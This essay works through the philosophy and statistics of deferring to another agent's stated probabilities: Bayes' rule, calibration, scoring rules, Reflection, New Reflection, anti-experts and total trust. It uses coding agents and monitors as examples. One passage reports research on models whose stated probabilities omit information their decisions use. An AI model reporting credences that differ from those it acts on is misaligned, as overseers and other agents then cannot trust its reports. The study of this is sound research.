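# When an AI agent should defer to another agent's reported probabilities

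## What it means to defer to a reported probability

An agent defers to a reported probability when it adopts another agent's stated probability for a claim as its own, or at least adjusts its own in response. People do this with weather forecasts and medical prognoses. AI systems do it too, since developers now often have several language models work on one task and share estimates with each other. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed conflicting rules for when deferring is reasonable.

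A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands on its own. Suppose one has written a patch and assigns a 40% probability to the patch being safe to merge. A second model, which has read other files in the same repository, reports 80%. What probability should the first agent now assign?

Agents working on the same task commonly have different information. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that coding agents may inspect different files when a repository is too large for any one model's context window (the text it can process at once). Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded a case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* in which two agents gave different estimates. One agent, which had seen the task and the repository but no patch, estimated a 45% chance of success, on the grounds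 that anyone would be unlikely to get an exact Chromium setting right without outside documentation. Another, which had seen the finished patch, estimated 82%. The patch failed. One failure can't show which estimate deserved more weight, but it does show that a later estimate made with more information isn't automatically the one to copy.

There are five main answers to the coding agent's question:

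- It should adopt the reported number and go to 80%, provided the second model counts as an expert on the matter.
- It should ask whether it would rather let the second model make the merge decision, and if so move with the report, though not necessarily all the way to 80%.
- It should treat the report as evidence, like a test result, and ask how much more often the second model says "80%" about safe patches than about unsafe ones.
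- It should send its own 40% back, let the second model revise, and keep trading numbers until the two agree.
- It should stay at 40%, leave the second model at 80%, and let a fixed formula such as an average combine the two once at the end, which statisticians call pooling.

The last two conflict. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's reasoning step by step and keeps its scoring agents in complete isolation. The paper contrasts this with Morris DeGroot's classic model, in which agents repeatedly shift towards a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions.

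### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a claim. The reporter is the agent that states its credence, and the receiver is the agent that must decide what to do with it. The receiver needs a conditional probability, which is its probability for A supposing that B is true, given by P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). In *Local and Global Deference*, the philosopher Gallow writes the simplest rule of deference as C(A | E(A) = n) = n, where C is the receiver's credence and E is the expert's. This means that the receiver's credence in A is n, supposing that the expert's credence in A is n.

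Nothing in the probability calculus forces that equation on the coding agent. Suppose that, before it hears anything, it expects the second model to come back with either 80% or 20%, and spreads its credence like this:

| | Patch safe | Patch unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Second model reports 80% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Second model reports 20% | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The left column adds up to 0.40, the agent's starting credence. If the second model reports 80%, the agent should move to 0.28 / 0.40, which is 70%. If the model reports 20%, the agent should move to 0.12 / 0.60, which is 20%. The agent can therefore coherently adopt the low report as its own credence while discounting the high one.

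Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that separates what the receiver already thought from what the report adds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The agent's prior odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or two to three. By its own lights the second model would report 80% about a safe patch with probability 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7, and about an unsafe one with probability 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2, so the ratio is 3.5. Multiply, and the odds become seven to three, or 70%. To land on 80% the agent would need a ratio of 6. Notice that the figure "80%" does no arithmetical work here. It is the name of a signal, and a green light with the same ratio would have moved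 the agent just as far.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each report adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with an old laboratory game. A language model must judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from, and a simulated reporter tells it the colour of another chip. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the experimenters don't tell the model this figure. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and 30% of those in the blue urn are. A report of "red" from a perfectly truthful reporter then multiplies the odds on the red urn by about 2.3. The same report from a reporter who tells the truth 80% of the time multiplies them by about 1.6, and from one who flips a coin it leaves them unchanged. A reporter who always names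 the wrong colour is as useful as the truthful one, as long as the receiver knows to reverse the report.

### Calibration and scoring

A receiver could get such ratios mostly from the reporter's record. The usual test of a record is calibration, which means that of the claims to which the reporter gave probability p, a share p turned out true. The agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues fell well short of this. But even perfect calibration doesn't make reports useful. A model that knows 35% of patches succeed and reports 35% for every patch is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a receiver tell which patches are more likely to succeed.

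Calibration also describes the reporter's cases as a whole, but the receiver needs the probability for cases that match its own forecast. Suppose the second model gave 80% to 100 patches, and 80 of them were safe. On 50 of those patches, the coding agent had said 40%, and 35 were safe. On the other 50, it had said 90%, and 45 were safe. The second model's 80% is right on average but wrong within each group, and a coding agent that starts at 40% should again go to 70%. The second model's forecast lacks what Shi and colleagues call cross-calibration, a stricter property that requires a forecast to stay calibrated when the cases are also sorted by a second agent's forecast.

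A scoring rule gives each forecast its own score. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the patch turns out to be safe, the second model's 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the coding agent's 40% scores 0.36. If it turns out to be unsafe, they score 0.64 and 0.16.

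The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects its best score by reporting its true credence, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. A forecaster with credence 0.8 who reports 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting either 0.7 or 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.17. In general, with credence p and report r, the expected penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), and the forecaster controls only the first term. By contrast, a rule that penalizes the plain distance between the report and the outcome rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, a forecaster with credence 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 if it reports 0.8 and 0.20 if it reports 1.

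Economists pay human subjects according to proper scoring rules to encourage honest answers. It is doubtful that this method works for language models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note that it requires an assumption about the forecaster's preferences that is hard to justify for a language model, and that it is difficult to offer a model a credible reward in a simulation. A scoring rule can still be used to grade a model's forecasts, but this doesn't guarantee that the model was optimizing for a good score.

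### What a system acts on, what it reports, and what is true

Yamin and colleagues distinguish three probabilities: the one an agent acts on, the one it states, and the one the evidence supports. The patch is either safe or not, so the third probability is how often patches with this evidence are safe. An agent may be mistaken in good faith, stating the probability it acts on when the evidence supports a different one. Or training may have taught a model to state distorted probabilities while basing its decisions on more accurate ones.

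Yamin and colleagues test for the second fault, in which a model's reports leave out information that its choices use, without looking inside the model. They collect cases in which the model stated the same probability and check whether its choices still help to predict what happened. For example, the second model might regularly report 80% for each of two patches but request human review only of the one that later breaks. Its choices would then be drawing on information missing from its reports. The researchers found such leakage in four medical settings, though not much of it in the strongest models.

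An agent can also give a good report and then act badly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, navigate a text maze. They describe three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway. Three examples don't establish how often this happens, but they do show that a model doesn't always use what it can report.

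Deferring to a language model's reported probability presupposes that the model has something worth calling a credence. Smolin and Wilder tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), using 500 cases from each of three domains: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 different requests, some for a probability and some for a decision or a bet. They checked whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the remaining responses. That number ranked the remaining responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. So the term "credence" seems to fit strong models on yes-or-no questions like these, and to fit more loosely elsewhere.

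A receiver can defer to what the reporter says or to what the reporter does. The essay *Dangers of deference* recommends keeping track of which, because believing someone's testimony differs from deferring to a belief inferred from their actions. If the second model reports 80% and then declines to merge the patch when it has the chance, the coding agent has two pieces of evidence, and they conflict unless the second model thinks a 20% risk is too high.

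### Reading a probability from a language model

There are three common ways to get the number, and they measure different things.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a follow-up message that requests only the probability that the model's guess is correct. A parser then extracts the number and discards any value outside the range from 0 to 1. This gives the model's stated credence, which is text generated in answer to a particular question, and a differently worded question may get a different number.

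Another way to get a probability is to run the model many times on the same input, with some randomness, and count how often it gives each answer. If it calls the patch safe in eight of ten independent runs, the probability is 80%. This measures how stable the verdict is from run to run, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a hybrid method that takes the majority answer and averages the confidence the model stated in the runs that gave that answer.

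The third way is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, as in a baseline in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), gives the probability that the model would write those exact words after its reasoning. This is not quite the probability that the answer is true, because a claim with many natural phrasings splits its probability among them, and long answers tend to get lower probabilities than short ones. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, one of the measures in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), is one way to correct for length.

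Another method measures the model's confidence in a claim more directly. An evaluator shows the model a finished answer, asks whether it is true or false, and computes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the probabilities of those two words. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) traces this method to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. The evaluator can also combine this approach with asking the model to state its confidence, by averaging the numbers it might write, weighted by the token probabilities of their digits. If the model is equally likely to write a number in the 0.30s or the 0.90s, the result is about 0.65, which the model would rarely write itself.

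An agent that gets a message from another agent usually has only the probability that agent stated when asked. It can rarely rerun the other agent to count how often each answer comes up, or see the token probabilities behind its text.

### Who is reporting, and on which questions

An expert here is a source whose opinions ought to guide yours. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) counts as experts people who are smarter and better informed than you, your current evidence, and the objective chances. The second model could reasonably be called an expert if it had read the other files as well as everything the coding agent read, and reasoned at least as well. If it read only the other files, each agent has evidence that the other lacks, and the second model is better described as a peer, meaning another agent working on the same question that has not been shown to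 know better.

An agent that receives a probability from a peer needs some basis for estimating the peer's reliability. *UMAS* (2026), a method for measuring uncertainty in teams of language models, scores a peer by how confident it is relative to the agent revising its answer. The paper presents the score as a heuristic, not a truth detector. This caveat is serious because the method treats a confidently wrong peer as credible.

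A monitor reads another agent's work and reports the probability that something is wrong, so a monitor's 20% corresponds to the second model's 80%. Kaddour and colleagues had one agent judge another's progress when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were done, and had others review the finished patch. All the reviewing agents had read-only access, and none could run the tests. A monitor may therefore have less information about the code than the agent it watches. It is useful because it checks the work separately, and its report usually leads to a decision to merge the work, block it or call a human.

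Whoever the reporter is, the receiver also has to settle how far the deference extends. Dorst and colleagues separate global deference, on every question, from local deference, on some: you defer to the forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. If the US National Weather Service began to publish forecasts of Nvidia's share price, the essay *local trust* remarks, you should probably ignore them. (Gallow uses the same two words for something else, namely whether you condition on the expert's probability for one proposition or on all its probabilities at once.)

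The difference matters a good deal when the receiver lets the other agent make decisions as well as adopting its opinions. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) show in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that delegating every possible decision to an AI system requires near-perfect agreement in values as well as trust in its beliefs, while delegating one kind of decision can be rational with much less. The coding agent needs to defer only on a narrow kind of question. It can accept the second model's judgment on whether the patch breaks a function in the files that model has read, and keep its own view on whether the patch does what the user asked for.

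## Adopting the number an expert reports

If the coding agent regards the second model as an expert on the patch, the simplest thing it can do is go straight to 80%. Philosophers call the principle behind this answer Reflection. Dorst and colleagues write it as

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ.

Here π is the receiver's credence function, which assigns a probability to every claim the receiver has an opinion about. P is the expert's credence function, whatever it is, and ρ is one particular function it might be. The dot stands for any claim. The formula means that, supposing the expert's credences are ρ, the receiver's credences are ρ too. A receiver that satisfies this also satisfies the simpler rule for one claim and one number. If the receiver would give the patch 80% on learning that the expert has any particular credence function that gives it 80%, then it would also do so on learning only that the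 expert gives the patch 80%.

### Why match the expert exactly

The best-known argument for matching treats chance, rather than another agent, as the expert. Chance here means the probability that a physical process has of producing an outcome, regardless of what anyone believes. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis asked how credence should follow chance. Suppose a coin will be tossed at noon. If you are sure that its chance of landing heads is 50%, your credence in heads should be 50%. Now suppose you also know that the coin's centre of mass is off, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it landed heads about 90% of the time. If you nevertheless remain sure that the chance this time is 50%, Lewis's answer is "Still 50%". The earlier tosses are evidence about the outcome only because they are evidence about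 the chance, and you are already sure of the chance.

Lewis called this the Principal Principle. In symbols, C(A | X and E) = x, where C is a reasonable initial credence function, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is any admissible evidence. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only through the chance. A reliable witness's report of how the coin landed is inadmissible. If the witness tells you it was heads, your credence should be close to 100%, even though you still think the chance just before noon was 50%.

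Lewis's last question concerns a person who doesn't know the chance of heads. They give 27% credence to it being 50%, 22% to it being 35%, and 51% to it being 80%. Their credence in heads should be the weighted average, 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8, which is 62%.

A receiver that satisfies Reflection must likewise start from the average of the reports it expects from the expert, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The coding agent in the previous section started at 40%, but the reports it expected averaged 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%, so it couldn't match both reports. To match both from 40%, it would have to expect the high report just one time in three. So whether a receiver can reasonably adopt a reported number depends on what it thought of the reporter beforehand.

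Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should treat their own future credences as Lewis treated chances. Supposing that you will give rain a probability of 25% tomorrow, you should give it 25% now. The idea is attractive because your later self will usually know what you know today and a little more. Haim Gaifman wrote about "experts" in a similar sense in 1988, and Elga applies the word to his local weather forecaster in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). He matches her probability for rain because he thinks she has all his information about the weather and he trusts how she forms opinions from it.

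A receiver that satisfies Reflection treats its own evidence as adding nothing to the report. Suppose the coding agent has read a test log, so π already incorporates what it learned there. If the log still made a difference after the second model reported, the coding agent's probability would differ from the reported number, and the equation would fail. An agent that satisfies the equation is therefore committed to the view that the report already allows for what the log shows, or that the log doesn't matter. The agent also adopts the expert's way of responding to later evidence. Since it adopts the whole of ρ, it adopts ρ's conditional probabilities, so π(H | P = ρ and E) = ρ(H | E) for any claim H and any new evidence E on which the expert has an opinion.

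### When the receiver knows something the reporter does not

Agents that have read different files will rarely meet this condition. Elga's own example is a forecaster who doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. She gives rain 5%. He would be foolish to drop to 5%, but he would also be foolish to ignore her, since she knows far more about the weather than he does. His probability should be what hers would be if she knew about the seeding. In symbols,

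π(H | P = ρ) = ρ(H | X),

where X is the receiver's extra information. Elga calls an advisor in this role a guru, and keeps "expert" for one whose unconditional credences he would adopt. The philosopher Ned Hall drew a similar line, between an expert that has more evidence and an expert that is good at judging evidence. A receiver can defer to the second sort of expert even when it knows things the expert doesn't.

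Suppose a monitor reports a 30% probability that the patch has a bug. It also thinks that a certain test would fail with probability 0.9 if there is a bug and 0.1 if there isn't. You have run the test and it failed, but the monitor doesn't know this. By the monitor's estimates, the probability of a bug and a failed test is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of no bug and a failed test is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Its probability of a bug given the failure is therefore 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%. If you defer to the monitor's judgement, you should adopt 79% rather than the reported 30%, which doesn't account for the test result.

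Unlike most human advisors, a language model will answer as many such conditional questions as the receiver asks. But the answers are only useful if the monitor's 30% does not already reflect the failed test, since otherwise the receiver will count the failure twice. The monitor's conditional credences must also fit together. If it answers three separate questions with 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, and then says 50% when asked directly how probable a bug is if the test fails, the receiver has no single opinion to defer to. In experiments by Smolin and Wilder, one hidden number could predict a strong model's various answers about a case, but this doesn't settle whether the model's conditional credences are equally orderly.

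X must also include everything relevant that the receiver knows and the reporter doesn't. Suppose the receiver knows that the test is flaky and fails half the time on patches with no bug. A monitor that knew this would replace its 0.1 with 0.5, and its conditional credence would be 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or about 44%. A receiver that includes the failure in X but omits the flakiness will greatly overestimate the probability of a bug. A coding agent that has read forty files may find it impractical to state X in full.

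It may be easier to send the monitor the log and ask again. If the monitor updates by Bayes' rule, its new report will equal its old credence conditional on the log, and the receiver can adopt the new number outright. This assumes that the monitor responds to the log the way it expected to, which someone would have to check.

The same amendment protects van Fraassen's principle from one class of counterexamples. Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year. He should adopt the credence his future self would have if given his present memories, which is high, rather than the doubt he expects to have. A related case involves losing track of time. You are waiting without a watch for a train that has a 50% probability of arriving in exactly one hour and otherwise will never arrive. After 55 minutes your credence that it will arrive will have fallen to perhaps 40%, because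 for all you know the hour has already passed. Your present credence should still be 50%. Elga handles this case by adding the condition that you should match what your future self would believe supposing that exactly 55 minutes have passed. Anyone reading forecasts from a model that doesn't know today's date faces a similar problem.

Conditional deference doesn't help if the reporter's judgement is at fault. Giving a drunk forecaster more data, for example, won't make her reliable. Elga thinks that complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable, for two reasons. First, Reflection applies to every credence the expert might turn out to have, however strange. He would follow a forecaster who was confident of snow tomorrow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Second, someone who isn't certain of their ability to pick advisors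 shouldn't trust any advisor absolutely, even a perfect one.

Limiting deference to one subject doesn't fully solve this either. Elga credits Rich Thomason with observing that any sort of evidence might bear on the weather, so deferring completely about the weather could mean deferring about anything. Similarly, whether a patch is safe can depend on a configuration file, a vendor's undocumented behaviour or what the user meant by "safe".

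### Experts that doubt themselves

Even in idealized cases, Reflection has a logical problem with modest experts, which are not certain that their own credences are the ones worth deferring to. Even a perfectly rational expert can be modest, as an example in Elga's (2013) *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* shows. Ground control warns a perfectly rational pilot that there is a 99% chance that his air is about to run low on oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational while everything still seemed fine to him. His air in fact stays normal and his reasoning stays perfect. But until somebody tells him so, he should doubt that his reasoning is perfect, because being certain would mean ignoring a credible warning.

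Reflection can't hold for an expert like this. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the receiver satisfies Reflection and gives some positive probability to the expert's credences being ρ.
2. Reflection covers every claim, including the claim that the expert's credences are ρ. Applied to that claim, it gives π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = ρ(P = ρ).
3. The left side is the probability of a claim on the supposition that the very same claim is true, so it equals 1.
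4. Therefore ρ(P = ρ) = 1, which means that an expert with credences ρ is certain that those are the expert's credences.

If the expert gave that claim only 70%, the receiver would have to give it both probability 1 and probability 0.7. So a receiver can satisfy Reflection only if it is sure that the expert has no such doubts.

The problem can affect ordinary claims as well as claims about who is an expert, so the coding agent may not avoid it by asking only about the patch. Elga shows this with a clock example he takes from Timothy Williamson and David Christensen. You glance at a clock that has no minute marks and whose minute hand jumps once a minute. It reads 12:17, but your eyesight can't distinguish that from 12:16 or 12:18. The rational response is to give about a third of your credence to each of those three times and 1% to all other times combined.

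You give 99% credence to the claim that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18. If the clock had read 12:18, the rational response would have been to spread your credence over 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19, which gives the claim only about 66%. The same goes for 12:16. So if you suppose that the rational credence in the claim is 66%, you can infer that the time is either 12:16 or 12:18, which makes the claim certainly true. Reflection would then require you to give the claim 66%, when you should give it 100%.

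This happens because the expert's credence is itself evidence about the time, and the expert hasn't taken that evidence into account. Usually an expert's credence isn't extra evidence of this kind. Elga contrasts the clock case with an optimist who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed, and who admits that he is often overconfident about good outcomes and never underconfident. If he supposes that the rational credence is 66%, he should come down to about 66%, because this fact about rationality gives him no special evidence about the talks. For most questions about a patch, the coding agent is probably more like the optimist than the clock-watcher. But it can't assume this if the second model's confidence depends on the disputed feature of the code.

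Elga considers several ways out. One could deny that modesty is ever rational, but then the pilot would have to be certain that he is fine. One could deny that opinions about what it is rational to believe systematically constrain other opinions, but then it would be hard to explain what is wrong with someone who is certain that he should be 99% confident of rain but is only 1% confident of it. Or one could accept that the ideals of rationality conflict. Elga prefers amending the principle to any of these options.

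### New Reflection

The amended principle is

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ).

When supposing that the expert's credences are ρ, the receiver adopts the credences that ρ gives on the same supposition. Dorst and colleagues call this New Reflection. It is a special case of conditional deference in which the extra information is that the expert's credences are ρ.

Elga's main argument for conditioning an expert's probabilities on the claim that he is the expert comes from Hall. You face a panel of purported experts, Cassandra, Merlin and Sherlock, and don't know which is the true one. You want to know how likely rain is tomorrow, supposing that Sherlock is the true expert and that many people will carry umbrellas. You should use Sherlock's probability for rain conditional on the umbrellas, because he may not know about them. He may also not know that he is the true expert, so you should condition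 his probability on that too.

The difference can be large. Suppose the second model is 70% confident that its own credences are the ones to defer to on this repository. It thinks the patch is 90% likely to be safe if they are and 40% likely if they aren't, so it reports 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. If the coding agent supposes that the second model is the expert, it would adopt 75% under Reflection and 90% under New Reflection. New Reflection gives the higher number because the supposition rules out the case in which the second model would assign 40%.

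In practice the coding agent learns what the second model reports, but not whether the second model is the expert. If it shares the second model's doubts, giving a 70% chance that the second model is the expert and agreeing on the 40% if it isn't, it also arrives at 75%. If it puts that chance at only 50%, it arrives at 65%. It shouldn't start from the reported 75% and then lower it because the second model might be wrong about the repository, since the second model has already made that deduction. The coding agent can't tell from a bare number how much self-doubt is already built into it, which is one more reason to ask for conditional credences.

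Elga also derives New Reflection, for a special case, from a premise that is very hard to reject: a rational agent that is certain what its credences ought to be has those credences. In this case, a rational agent updates by Bayes' rule, knows that this is the rational way to update, and then learns that its ideal credence function is ρ. Its credences are now π(· | P = ρ). The ideal credences, updated on the same information, are ρ(· | P = ρ). The agent is certain of this, so by the premise π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ), which is New Reflection.

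This resolves the clock case. The credence function that would be ideal at 12:18 gives the claim about 66%. But it would be ideal only if the time were 12:18, so on the supposition that it is ideal, it gives the claim 100%, and the clock-watcher and the informed expert agree.

Philosophers of chance had reached the same point earlier. On theories like Lewis's, facts about chance reduce to what happens in the world, and some futures that have a chance of happening would have made today's chances different. Chances of this kind are modest experts, so the Principal Principle leads to contradiction. According to *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, Lewis at first despaired of a solution, but by 1994 work mainly by Thau and Hall had persuaded him that slightly adjusting the meaning of "chance" would solve the problem. Philosophers still disagree about the solution. *Raid* rejects the assumption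 that anyone who uses information about chances must conditionalize on the theory of chance behind it. Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), disputes the common view that having to modify the Principal Principle is a serious drawback. Pettigrew and Titelbaum, in *Deference Done Right* (2014), applied three principles from this debate to other experts, such as one's own future credences and highly rational agents, and concluded that two of the three face insurmountable problems. Dorst and colleagues count Pettigrew and Titelbaum among the defenders of New Reflection.

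### The anti-expert

New Reflection allows a receiver to defer to modest experts. It also allows something much less welcome. Dorst and colleagues give an example with just two possibilities, a and b. To make it concrete, let a bug be in either module a or module b. The receiver is at 50-50. The supposed expert's credences depend on where the bug is:

| | Expert's credence in a | Expert's credence in b |
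|---|---|---|
| Bug is in module a | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bug is in module b | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The source always leans towards the wrong module, so it is an anti-expert, a source whose credences you expect to point away from the truth. The receiver knows this and has no information about the bug that the source lacks.

Suppose the receiver lets the source choose between two bets. A bet on a wins 1 if the bug is in module a and loses 1 if it is in module b, and a bet on b does the reverse. If the bug is in module a, the source expects −0.6 from betting on a and +0.6 from betting on b, so it bets on b and loses 1. If the bug is in module b, it bets on a and loses 1. The receiver should therefore expect to lose 1 by letting the source choose, but to break even by picking a module at random. The source is also less accurate than the receiver. Its Brier penalty is always 0.64, and the receiver's is always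 0.25.

This source nevertheless passes New Reflection. Its credence in a is 0.2 only if the bug is in module a, so the receiver is certain of a on the supposition that the source has those credences. On the same supposition, the source's own credence in a is also 1, as New Reflection requires. The same holds for b. As Dorst and colleagues explain, New Reflection constrains what the receiver thinks of the expert's informed credences, the ones it would have after learning that it is the expert. It leaves open almost everything about the credences the expert actually has.

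Which of these the receiver uses matters a great deal for an AI system. If a source always rates the wrong module more likely to contain a bug, a coding agent that knows this can reverse the report and find the bug every time, as with the reporter who always named the wrong chip colour. A pipeline that sends a repair agent to whichever module the source rates more likely will always send it to the wrong one.

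Another weakening of Reflection requires your credence to equal your best estimate of the expert's credence. Dorst and colleagues attribute versions of it to Jenann Ismael and others. The anti-expert passes this test too, because the receiver's estimate of its credence in a is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is the receiver's own credence. The test can also exclude a plainly helpful source. Suppose a source's credence in a is 0.9 when a is true and 0.2 when b is true. It is closer to the truth than the receiver in both cases, but it fails the test because the receiver's estimate of its credence in a is 0.55 and the receiver's own credence is 0.5.

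A defender of New Reflection can answer that the principle was meant to cover how you should use an expert's credences, and that picking the expert is a separate job. For some kinds of expert, a general theory might also rule out the anti-expert's pattern. Dorst and colleagues allow that the correct account of objective chance could rule it out for chances. This defence seems reasonable for chance and for ideal rationality. It is weaker for a second language model, because there is no guarantee that the model lacks the pattern, and the receiver's main problem is to find out whether the model is an expert at all.

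A better defence is that New Reflection is necessary for deference even if it isn't sufficient. Dorst and colleagues accept this, and their argument uses a conditional bet. Suppose New Reflection fails for the coding agent because, conditional on the second model being the expert, that model gives the patch a 90% probability of being safe and the coding agent gives it 60%. A bet gains 0.25 if the patch is safe and loses 0.75 if it isn't, but is called off if the second model isn't the expert. When the bet applies, the second model expects to gain 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.15, so it would accept. The coding agent expects to lose 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15, so it would refuse. Whenever New Reflection fails, there is a bet of this kind on which the receiver would rather decide for itself.

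A receiver willing to leave every decision to an expert must therefore satisfy New Reflection and a further condition that excludes the anti-expert. Dorst and colleagues propose total trust, which requires that when the receiver learns that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, the receiver's own estimate is also at least *t*. The anti-expert fails this condition because a receiver that learns that the anti-expert's credence in *a* is at least 0.8 should drop its own credence in *a* to zero.

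## Deferring to whoever you would let decide

Total trust comes from Dorst and colleagues' proposal that you defer to an expert when, for any decision you might face, you would rather make it using the expert's credences than your own. They call this condition Value, and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. To defer in this sense, the coding agent has to be willing to let the second model's probabilities determine whether to merge the patch, whether to call a human and how many tests to run.

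To state this exactly, treat an option as a list of payoffs, one for each way things might be. Merging the patch might be worth 1 if it is safe and −5 if it isn't, and leaving it alone might be worth 0 either way. A decision problem is a finite set of options. Let S be the policy of taking whichever option has the highest expected payoff by the expert's credences, whatever those turn out to be. Value requires

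E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O)

for every decision problem and every option O in it. E_π is the receiver's expectation, meaning the average of the possible payoffs weighted by the receiver's credences. The receiver makes this comparison before it hears what the expert thinks. The payoffs are the receiver's own, and only the probabilities come from the expert.

One argument for Value is that a receiver about to adopt credences it doesn't value can be exploited. Dorst and colleagues show that a bookmaker could offer it one set of bets before the change and another after, with the option to decline each time. If the receiver picked what looked best each time, it would be certain to lose money overall.

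### An expert you would trust but not match

Suppose again that a bug is in either module a or module b, and that the receiver is at 50-50. This time the expert leans the right way:

| | Expert's credence in a | Expert's credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| Bug is in module a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bug is in module b | 0.2 | 0.8 |

This expert is modest because, if the bug is in module a, it still gives 10% to the bug being in module b, where its credences would be different. So the receiver can't satisfy Reflection. When the receiver learns that the expert gives module a 90%, it can work out that the bug must be there, and it should raise its own credence in module a to 100%.

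But the receiver should let this expert bet on its behalf. Suppose a bet wins x if the bug is in module a and loses y if it is in module b. When the expert's probability for module a is 90%, it accepts if y is less than 9x. When that probability is 20%, it accepts only if y is less than x/4. The receiver, deciding for itself, would accept if y were less than x.

- If y is below x/4, the expert always accepts and so would the receiver, so delegating changes nothing.
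- If y is between x/4 and 9x, the expert accepts exactly when the bet wins. That is worth x/2 to the receiver on average, while deciding for itself is worth (x − y)/2 or nothing.
- If y is above 9x, the expert always refuses and so would the receiver.

Delegating is never worse, and the same is true of bets on module b, because the expert's credences are closer to the truth than the receiver's wherever the bug is.

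### Why total trust is equivalent to Value

Value is awkward to check directly because there is no end of possible decisions. Total trust relates the two agents' opinions instead. In symbols, it requires that

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. X can be anything with a definite value in each possible situation, such as the number of tests that will fail or the cost of an outage. E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, whatever that is. A probability is the special case in which X is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. The mirror image follows too: on learning that the expert's estimate is at most t, the receiver's own estimate is at most t.

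The inequality allows for modest experts. A receiver that learns such an expert's exact credences may have to go past them, as it went from 90% to 100% above. But the news that an expert's estimate is high should, if anything, raise that estimate, so the receiver can rely on it staying above the threshold.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a receiver satisfies Value if and only if it satisfies total trust. To see why Value requires total trust, suppose total trust fails for some X and t. Then the receiver, on learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, estimates X at only r, which is less than t. Suppose the choice is between X and a fixed sum s, where s is below t but above r and above any estimate below t that the expert might have. The expert takes X when its estimate is at least t, and the receiver expects only r in those cases. Otherwise the expert takes s. The receiver therefore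 expects more from always taking s than from letting the expert choose, so Value fails.

The anti-expert, which always leans towards the wrong module, is an example. Let X be worth 1 if the bug is in module a and nothing otherwise, and let s be 0.5. The anti-expert takes X only when the bug is in module b, where X is worth nothing. Delegating is therefore worth 0.25 on average, while always taking s is worth 0.5.

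For the converse, suppose that Value fails, so the receiver expects to do better with some fixed option than by following S. The argument then runs as follows:

1. For each option O, consider the gain from taking O instead of following S, which is O − S. Go through every option and every set of credences the expert might have, and find the largest expected gain. Call it t.
2. This t must be positive. If no possible expert expected a gain from any option, total trust would require the receiver to expect none either.
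3. Take the option that produced t, and suppose that the expert's estimate of the gain from it is at least t. It must then be the expert's favourite option, because a better one would have an expected gain above t.
4. But S always takes the expert's favourite. Here S and the option are the same thing, so the gain is zero.
5. So on learning that the expert's estimate of this gain is at least t, the receiver's own estimate is zero, which is less than t. Total trust fails.

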